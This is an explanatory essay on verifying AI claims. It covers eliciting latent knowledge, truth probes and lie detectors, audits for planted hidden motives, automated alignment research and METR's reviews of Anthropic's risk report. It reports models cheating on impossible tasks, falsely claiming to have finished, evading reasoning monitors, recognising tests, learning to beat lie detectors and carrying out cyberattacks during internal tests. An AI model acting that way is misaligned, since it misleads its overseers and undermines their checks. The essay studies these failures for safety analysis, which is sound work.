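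### From 49 out of 50 to a time machine

Suppose Astra, or a successor, announces that time travel is possible. A source that was right 49 times out of 50 might seem very likely to be right again.

Fifty questions give only a rough estimate of the success rate. For a score of 49, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 99.9%. If the true rate were 89.4%, a score of 49 or 50 would occur 2.5% of the time, as would a score of 49 or less if the true rate were 99.95%. To show with 95% confidence that a system errs less than once in a thousand answers, testers would need about 3,000 correct answers in a row.

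Like OPERA's six sigma, the interval accounts only for chance error, and it applies only to questions from the same pool as the fifty. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist extends a known result by known methods. They point out that a calculation with a checkable answer appears only late in research, after somebody has built a theory and asked a good question about it. A claim about time travel would depend mostly on those earlier stages.

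Astra's record on harder questions is much worse. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 problems, all still open in August 2026, from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. They gave each of five AI systems $300 per problem to find a proof that Lean would accept.

| Test | Kind of question | GPT-6 Astra's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheoPhysEval | Calculations that take an expert about a day | 49 of 50 | 89% to 99.9% |
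| First Proof, third batch | Theorems with an unpublished human proof | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Problems that nobody had solved | 2 of 68 | 0.4% to 10% |

The other four systems solved none of the Erdős problems. Lean rejects failed proofs, so they wouldn't be announced, and Astra's score of 3% therefore doesn't mean that 97% of its announcements about such problems would be false. Where no such checker exists, the reliability of an announcement depends on how often the system presents a wrong answer to a problem it can't solve.

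If a system can solve 30 out of 1,000 questions of this difficulty, and it also presents convincing wrong answers to 1% of the other 970, about three quarters of the answers it presents will be right. If it does so for 10%, only about a quarter will be right. If it answers everything, the figure is 3%. In First Proof, Astra submitted a proof for every problem, including the three it failed to solve. Its 98% on the physics calculations is almost no evidence of how often it presents wrong answers to questions it can't solve, because there were so few of those questions.

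Much of an AI system's public record also comes from announcements that companies choose to make. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not." OpenAI's October papers covered about 9% of the problems the model had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives a figure of 45% for an earlier announcement. OpenAI deserves some credit for making the comparison possible. But a published record always reflects both the model and whatever filter its results went through, such as Lean or a reviewer. If the filter cannot check a claim about time travel, that claim came from a different process than the one the record describes.

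TheoPhysEval avoids this problem because it fixed its questions beforehand and reported every result. But like the tests of quantum computers on small programs, it cannot rule out a system that is honest only when people can check its work. Monitoring a system's reasoning may help, but OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when it told the models to evade monitoring. Astra still seemed to have trouble hiding the reasoning that complex tasks require.

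Random audits are a good defence when checking an answer takes a lot of work but is possible. A system gives 1,000 final answers, and people then pick 50 at random and check them thoroughly. Because the system could not predict which 50 they would pick, the result is a fair estimate for all 1,000. But if one of the 1,000 is the claim about time travel and nobody can check it, it will never be among the 50. The audit then covers only the other 999 answers, and the system may be able to identify the one left out.

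## Reading what a system knows from the inside: the guarded diamond

If nobody can check the claim about time travel, people could still try to find out whether the AI system believes it. Developers can look up every number inside a system they run, so in principle they could see whether it thinks its theory is true or only expects physicists to accept it. To do that, they would have to work out what the numbers mean, which is difficult.

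*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system contains a *predictor*, a network that forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system carries out the sequence whose forecast looks best to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one might let a thief swap the diamond for a perfect fake while the camera still shows a diamond on its pedestal.

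The predictor has to account for the swap to forecast that video correctly. In some sense it knows that the diamond is gone, although nothing on camera shows it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* means training a system to report what it knows in cases like this.

### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious method is to add a *reporter*, a second part that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers would train it on cases simple enough that people are sure of the answer, and hope it stays honest in harder ones.

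But training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person watching the video would believe.

| What happens | Used in training? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Still there | Still there |
| A thief carries it off in full view | Yes | Gone | Gone |
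| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | No, because people would get it wrong | Gone | Still there |

Both reporters get a perfect score in training, so the score gives no reason to expect training to produce the honest one. If people mislabel some training cases, the human simulator scores higher than the honest reporter, because it reproduces their mistakes.

### Three attempts to rule out the simulator

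Christiano and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which one player proposes a training method and another looks for a case where it fails.

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label each case, since the operator knows what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one of them, and an observer who checks only three others sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong in training. But a reporter that imitates an ideal observer, who checks all hundred, would pass every training case and still miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

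Another proposal is to penalise complicated reporters, because a human simulator must contain a whole model of how people think, whereas a translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary gets longer the more the predictor's representation of the world differs from ours. If the predictor tracks individual atoms, the entry for "diamond" could be longer than a model of a human observer.

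Developers could also penalise reporters that answer late. The predictor works out the theft before it works out the final video, so a translator can answer early, while a simulator apparently has to wait for the video. The counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera to show a diamond forever, and then steals the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether the thief will take it, so the simulator can answer before the translator.

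These counterexamples show that each method could fail, but not that it usually would. Christiano estimated that there is perhaps a 50% chance that a method exists that works even in the worst case.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, that no training method that relies only on a system's behaviour can guarantee honesty if the people grading its answers would make mistakes outside training, even if they make none during it. The method might instead produce a system that simulates the graders. If the graders make mistakes in training that follow a pattern the system can learn, every sufficiently capable system will simulate them. The theorem doesn't cover methods that also use information from inside the system.

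### A direction for truth

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple formula, often a weighted sum, that researchers fit to the activations to predict some property of the text. Researchers normally fit a truth probe using statements that people have labelled true or false, so it could detect what people believe rather than what is true.

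Collin Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labels altogether in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a question. They wrote each question out twice, once with each answer. A probe turned the activations for the two versions into probabilities of being true, p and q, and the search looked for the probe with the lowest average value of

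(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that gives every statement a probability near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25, and the inconsistent pair 0.9 and 0.8 scores 1.13.

Properties other than truth can pass this test. "A physicist would believe this" also tends to hold for one answer and fail for the other. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) showed that the search could detect whether an answer agreed with a character in the prompt instead of whether it was true.

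Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested this search and several alternatives on harder material in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem. When judging whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about arithmetic. The researchers could see these failures because they had the right answers. With a theory that nobody can check, a probe that had found the wrong property would still give confident answers.

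Probes that learn from labelled examples have had some success. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models trained to give wrong answers whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), simple probes could recover the right answers from the models' activations even when the models' answers were wrong. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also found that probes carried over reasonably well to new kinds of question. But *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes became much less reliable when judging a statement took even a few steps of computation, and judging a theory of quantum gravity would take far more.

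### Lie detectors

Lying means stating something you believe to be false, so researchers testing a lie detector need models that believe the opposite of what they say. Cooney, Africa and Irving, of the UK's AI Security Institute, looked at seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held such beliefs. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may just be repeating a phrase.

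*Did you lie?* (2026) trained 13 models that mention a secret in their private reasoning but deny it in their answers. One model believes the user is a woman. It uses the feminine form of the verb when it translates "I went to the bakery" into French, but when asked the user's gender, it says it doesn't know.

The table gives each detector's median *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it clears. Guessing scores 50%.

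| Detector | What it reads | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer | 85% | 52% |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Unrelated questions | How strongly the model leans to yes or no on 50 other questions | 85% | 50% |

Another AI system that read the private reasoning scored 82% on the models trained to lie. That score overstates how well the method works, because the team had used the same reasoning to confirm that the models believed their secrets, and had discarded responses where the reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. More encouragingly, when 31 models were told to lie, all the detectors tended to work better on the more capable ones. Nobody knows whether this also holds for models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot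 support confident claims about what a model believes.

They also found a calibration error in a well-known 2025 experiment, which had reported catching at least 96% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate. The corrected figure is 73.2%.

Even an accurate probe may be detecting something other than a lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes probes that could tell whether a model had instructions to be honest or to deceive, even when the text they examined made no claim. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified work ranked a guilty case above an innocent one about 98% of the time. It caught 56.8% of the guilty cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed 1%. Google's Gemini did the work, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The probe therefore picked up signs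 of falsification in the transcripts, which could help an auditor, but it could not have been reading Gemini's beliefs.

### Searching for a planted secret

An auditor who doesn't know which lie to look for has a harder job. Researchers study this by planting a secret in a model and asking people or other AI systems to find it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), the secret was a single word that the model would hint at but never state. Auditors could recover it by questioning the model or by examining its activations.

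In later tests, questioning often worked better. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) found that the best technique was to write the first words of the model's reply and let the model continue. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country. Their most effective tools used other AI systems to write many different prompts. Secrets were harder to find when the models had learned them from demonstrations instead of documents, and harder still when the models had been trained more thoroughly not to confess.

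Anthropic's newest tool describes a model's activations in text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have captured much of the information in the activation.

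Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of the new tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. The model had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in the software that scores AI systems' answers, such as favoring recipes with chocolate. It then learned to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor with the new tool found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. With other tools, it succeeded in less than 3%.

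That is a large improvement, but an audit that finds nothing is very weak evidence. Suppose half of all systems have a secret like this, and an audit finds it 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean audit lowers the chance of a secret only from 50% to 46%.

The descriptions can also be wrong. One quoted a line about a white jacket that was nowhere in the text. A reader can catch that kind of mistake by checking the text, but has nothing to check a description of the model's beliefs against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested such descriptions indirectly. In the descriptions, they found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. These signs tended to become rarer when the team made test questions more realistic. This is reasonable evidence that the tool detects suspicion,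 but not that the percentages are accurate.

All these methods get weaker if a system has learned to evade them. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports training a model to evade the paper's method, and recommends using the method only alongside other checks. Developers could cause the same problem by accident. If they penalised a system whenever a probe detected a lie, the system might learn to lie less, or to lie in ways the probe missed.

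### Sincere and wrong

Even if these problems were solved and people could read a system's beliefs perfectly, they would learn only that it believed its theory of time travel, not that the theory was true. Every member of the OPERA team would have passed a perfect lie detector test, because they honestly reported what their faulty timing system showed.

AI systems can be sincerely wrong too. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a model trained to accept any statement inside a special tag. Its rate of belief in false statements it had not seen in training rose from 9% to 65% after training on 100 facts, and to 86% after 10,000. A measure of whether the model internally treated the tagged statements as false stayed near zero, so as far as the researchers could tell, it was not pretending to believe them.

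Friedl and colleagues call an answer *honest* if it is the one the system rates most likely, and *truthful* if it is correct. They prove that the two coincide when the system is capable enough and has enough evidence to work out the right answer. The vault's system probably meets that condition, since it planned the actions that removed the diamond. A system with the same physics papers as everyone else may lack the evidence to determine whether a time machine would work.

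Suppose a system produces 100 theories that no experiment can test. It disbelieves 40, all of which are false, and believes the other 60, half of which are true. A perfect reading of its beliefs would let us discard the 40 it disbelieves, raising the share of true theories from 30% to 50%. Reading the same beliefs again cannot raise it further.

The reading would still be useful. If it showed that the system thought its own theory was false, it could save physicists years of work. If it showed that the system doubted one step in a long derivation, they could check that step first.

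Such a reading would be even more valuable for questions about what the system had done, such as whether it had tampered with the beacon test. In the earlier example, a one-in-a-million chance of a trick kept the odds that the device was real below one in a billion. If nearly all of that risk came from the AI system, and a reading would expose nine tricks out of ten, a reading that found no trick would raise that limit tenfold, to about one in 100 million. Those odds would still be far too low to justify believing in the device.

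### Concepts with no human counterpart

Even a perfect reading of what a system knows has to be put into words, which is sometimes easy. The vault's predictor might have no concept of "inside the vault", only a record of what is at each point in space. A reporter could search those points for the diamond and answer in ordinary language. Christiano and colleagues worry more about systems whose concepts are neither more detailed nor more general versions of ours and may have no short explanation. Friedl and colleagues set this case aside by assuming that people and the system divide the world into the same variables. They ask what an honest answer would mean if a question matched nothing in the system's model of the world.

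This could easily happen with time travel. In some theories of quantum gravity, time emerges only on large scales, much as a gas has a temperature but a single atom does not. If the AI system's theory is like this, the question "Does the traveller arrive before leaving?" may have no exact answer. A reporter trained always to answer would still give one, and it might well be the answer a physicist would give.

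It would be safer to ask about things people can see, such as whether today's printout will match tomorrow's pulse. If the theory predicts anything about the device, the system should be able to translate that into a prediction about the printout. But people can check a printout without examining what the system knows internally. They would need that examination most for the parts of the theory they cannot observe, which are also the parts most likely to use unfamiliar concepts.

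Plain-language descriptions might not reveal the problem. The text from Anthropic's tool let the second copy recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Some of the rest may be unimportant detail, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model may hold information it cannot express in language. If the tool described the system as believing that "the loop is stable", a physicist could not tell whether those words stated the belief exactly or were only the nearest English phrase.

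## The claim that a new AI system is safe

Suppose the AI system claims that it has designed a safe successor to itself. Wrongly believing this claim could be worse than wrongly believing the one about time travel, because people would then switch the successor on.

A claim that an AI system is safe is harder to test than the claim about time travel. Testers could ask the time machine for tomorrow's beacon pulse, and a wrong answer would refute the claim without hurting anyone. A safety claim is about what a system will do when it has a real chance to cause serious harm. Giving it control of a real power grid to find out would be too dangerous, so testers build imitations, and a dangerous system that recognises an imitation will behave as well as a safe one. These tests can therefore give strong evidence that a system is dangerous but much weaker evidence that it is safe.

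Researchers also don't agree on exactly what would have to be proved. They often replace "safe" with something narrower, such as "not scheming", where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A system could meet that standard and still cause a disaster by mistake. Whoever claims that a system is safe also usually gains if people believe it. A company has a product to sell, and an AI system vouching for its successor could benefit if the successor shares its goals.

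### Is research easier to check than to do?

People might still be able to check the claim if judging safety research is much easier than producing it. Paul Christiano thinks it is. In his 2022 LessWrong post *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he wrote that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". For example, someone who could never have invented the transistor can measure whether one amplifies a signal. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, made a similar argument that year, noting that reviewers spend hours on papers that took months to write.

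But a quick review can be a poor one. In 2014 the organisers of NIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. That was only a little better than chance, since two committees that each accepted 22.5% of papers at random, roughly the real acceptance rate, would have disagreed about 35%.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth rejects the general principle that checking a solution is easier than finding one. He thinks the intuition comes from problems like factoring, which theorists group together because their solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. This is easy, but no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

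A checker can avoid this problem by refusing any program that comes without a proof that it stops. The producer then has to do the hard part, which is finding the proof, as with a Lean proof. This works because "the program stops" has an exact meaning, unlike "the successor is safe".

Wentworth's more practical objection is that reviewers find only the flaws they think to look for. His example is a portable air conditioner with a single hose, which blows hot air out of a window. Warm air then leaks into the home through gaps elsewhere to replace it. The buyer feels a cold breeze and leaves a good review. Christiano agreed that the leak was real but thought it mattered much less than Wentworth did, and Wentworth later ran an experiment.

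A thermometer could help settle the argument, which is a point in Christiano's favour, since a flaw is often easy to check once someone has named it. Wentworth can reply that somebody had to name it first. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he argues that people who don't understand a problem can't reliably tell a good solution from one that only looks good. A second AI system could name the flaws, as in debate, but the check would then depend on whether that system finds the important one.

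### An air conditioner in an earlier century

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, uses a different air conditioner to make a stronger point. He imagines sending its design back several centuries. The machine compresses a gas, which heats it, and lets the heat escape outdoors. Then it lets the gas expand, which makes it cold enough to cool the room. A good metalworker of the time could check every joint in the drawing and still not know that cold air would come out, because the design relies on a relationship between a gas's pressure and temperature that nobody yet knew.

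People could miss a harmful effect in the same way. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that people can't inspect an AI system's plan and tell whether its consequences will be good, because the plan takes effect in a world they only partly understand. He adds that they could foresee everything the system's actions would do in a field only if the system were weaker than they are in that field.

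A safety test can miss a danger that nobody knows to check for, as happened with the gases used in real air conditioners. Early refrigerants were often poisonous or flammable, so chemists developed a new family of gases, later sold as Freon. In 1930 Thomas Midgley demonstrated their safety by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. He was right that the gas was neither poisonous nor flammable, but in 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that gases of this kind could destroy the ozone layer.

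People took 57 years to correct the problem with Freon, but they did it in time. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the gases. Christiano expects AI systems to become useful for research well before they are powerful enough to take over, which would give people a chance to learn from smaller mistakes. Yudkowsky answers that the first serious mistake with a system that can take over may leave nobody able to correct it.

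Besides reading the drawing, the metalworker could ask for every regularity the design relies on and test each one separately. He could start by checking that a hand pump gets warm in use. This could work well if the designer is honest and thorough. But it would fail if the designer left out one harmful regularity, because nothing in the drawing would show that anything was missing.

Much of the disagreement is about how far ahead of us the AI system is. Christiano is probably right about most research when the system is slightly ahead. But if it were as far ahead of us as we are of the metalworker, we would struggle to find a reviewer whose approval meant much.

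Safety claims are also harder to check than most research in that catching most of the flaws may not be enough. A reviewer who catches 99 flaws out of 100 is superb by academic standards, but the one they miss could be the one that makes the system unsafe.

### Honest research that misleads

Many people hope AI systems will do most of the work of making their successors safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this plan as a chain. Developers start with an agent they trust, which helps produce evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. The second agent does the same for a third, and so on. Each step ends in an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming.

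All four researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, helped invent debate. They argue that the plan could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage the research.

The trouble lies in *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear standard of success and which people tend to misjudge. One example is deciding what an experiment on a small, harmless model reveals about a large, dangerous one. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is also fuzzy, but it is easy to supervise. Human scientists get hard, fuzzy questions wrong too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Safety researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake, because it could lead to the release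 of a dangerous system.

Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons why errors could be harder to catch in AI-written research than in human work. One is that developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that survive are the ones reviewers miss. This reason has the best evidence, since in experiments with human graders, approval rose while accuracy hardly changed.

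AI systems also make mistakes people wouldn't. An agent might write a secret test for scheming and save it as "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested can read the name. That mistake is easy to fix once somebody notices it. But models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so the model being tested could recognise a test from clues no reviewer would think to check.

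The third reason, which is more speculative, is that a solution for a superhuman system may rest on arguments people can't follow. The Riemann proof shows that a correct argument can be almost unreadable, though Lean could check that proof. The fourth is that copies of one model share the same training and internal numbers, so they are more likely than separate human teams to make the same mistake. Another reason, given in the paper's introduction, is the volume of AI research, which could rush reviewers and make connections between results harder to spot.

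Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible programming tasks as evidence that current models misreport their work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29%. The testers caught these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible. The figures show that models produce false results under pressure, but the paper is an argument and does not measure how many false results get past a reviewer who doesn't know the answer.

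Joe Carlsmith took a more hopeful view in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), one of the essays that inspired the plan in the paper. He distinguishes experimental work, which people can evaluate in familiar ways, from conceptual work, which is much harder to judge. Agents that did experimental work safely could help people get better at judging conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues think experimental work is less straightforward than it looks, because even an agent running routine tests has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to present its findings.

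### Ten studies with one mistake

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is careful. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new agent isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how language models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

To see how much this matters, suppose a system is dangerous and each of ten studies has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing it. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten clear it is 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion. Now suppose there is a probability s that a shared flaw makes every study clear the system, and otherwise each errs separately with probability e. To keep each study's total at 10%, the two must satisfy

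s + (1 − s)e = 0.1

The last column of the table assumes that people start out thinking the system is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and that a safe system always passes.

| Chance of a shared flaw | Chance that all ten clear a dangerous system | Chance of danger after ten clean results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1.0% |
| 5% | 1 in 20 | 4.8% |
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 9.1% |

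In the bottom row, the ten studies provide no more evidence than one would. Ninety more of the same kind would add nothing, but one study that had the same error rate, used unrelated methods and also found the system safe would lower the chance of danger from 9.1% to 1.0%.

You can't tell from the ten results which row applies, because ten clean results look the same in every row. Comparing studies in pairs can also fail to show that their errors are linked. For example, three studies might have four equally likely outcomes: all three are wrong, only the first is wrong, only the second is wrong, or only the third is wrong. Each study is wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent. But all three are wrong together a quarter of the time, and with independent errors that would happen only an eighth of the time.

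The pattern can also change without warning. If a new agent learned to interfere with its own training, every study that had assumed it couldn't would become invalid at the same time.

Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods of scalable oversight don't handle this well. An ordinary debate follows one disputed step of an argument, but a safety assessment requires weighing many uncertain results that depend on one another. Prover-estimator debate is better suited to this, but it can cover only a few claims at a time.

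Most of the proposed research needs questions with known answers. Researchers could give an agent the notes from the first part of a finished project and compare its next steps with the human team's. They could test whether agents correctly predict groups of related events. One team could also have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team could try to find them with an agent's help.

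A more unusual idea is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check properly. The new studies would score well if a second agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People would have far less to read. But if the original research shared a mistake, a faithful condensation would reproduce it and score well for doing so.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

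Companies already publish safety assessments of this general kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight claims. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the report is 186 pages long and raises the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent security incidents, in which three of Anthropic's models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

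One of the eight claims is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe, hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Four lines of evidence support it: experience with earlier models, experience with training designed to be adversarial, the way Anthropic trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. Anthropic says each makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they would fail for different reasons. But if models can tell when somebody is testing them, good test results are weaker evidence for both the old models and the new ones. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

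METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the success of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

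That reason will get weaker as models improve. If a method would give a low estimate of risk whether the risk was low or high, that estimate is no evidence either way. In March, METR (2026) had raised a related doubt about how sensitive Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 were, since a model may notice that it is being tested.

An earlier review had also accepted a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed because of evidence that appeared later, including its own tests, but said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original report. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and catching small errors like this is a good reason to let outsiders see the data.

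### What reviewers see and readers don't

Jurkovic and colleagues call the October review relatively lightweight and say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company commented.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So the omissions made the company look better, intentionally or not, and a member of the public could not have noticed them.

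Anthropic has since given a METR team access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to see that material and publish their conclusions. It also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

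METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

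On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic had said in August, with less confidence than before, that this threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, had not been met.

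This disagreement is reassuring about METR's independence, but it doesn't show who is right. Readers are in the same position as physicists were before the Yang–Mills committee released its material, except that there is no formal proof to rerun later. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

The right to announce redactions helps because, without it, a review with its worst findings removed would look like one that found nothing. A veto over a whole review is a bigger problem, because the public might never learn that the review existed, and the published reviews would then be a selected sample.

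Anthropic has reasons to interpret evidence about its models favourably, and outsiders have accused it of doing so. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, about a letter to Congress. The letter blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders, and said they weren't evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. He also listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money. These measures are fair evidence that Anthropic takes safety seriously, but a company that does so can still fail to detect a dangerous model.

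The company could easily improve this process by publishing a hash of the withheld evidence, as the beacon testers did with their printout, and releasing the evidence once it had lost its commercial value. Readers could then check how good METR's judgment had been.

More reviewers would help too, if they worked separately. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and talking to other organisations. But if every reviewer starts from the same internal report, they may all miss whatever it leaves out.
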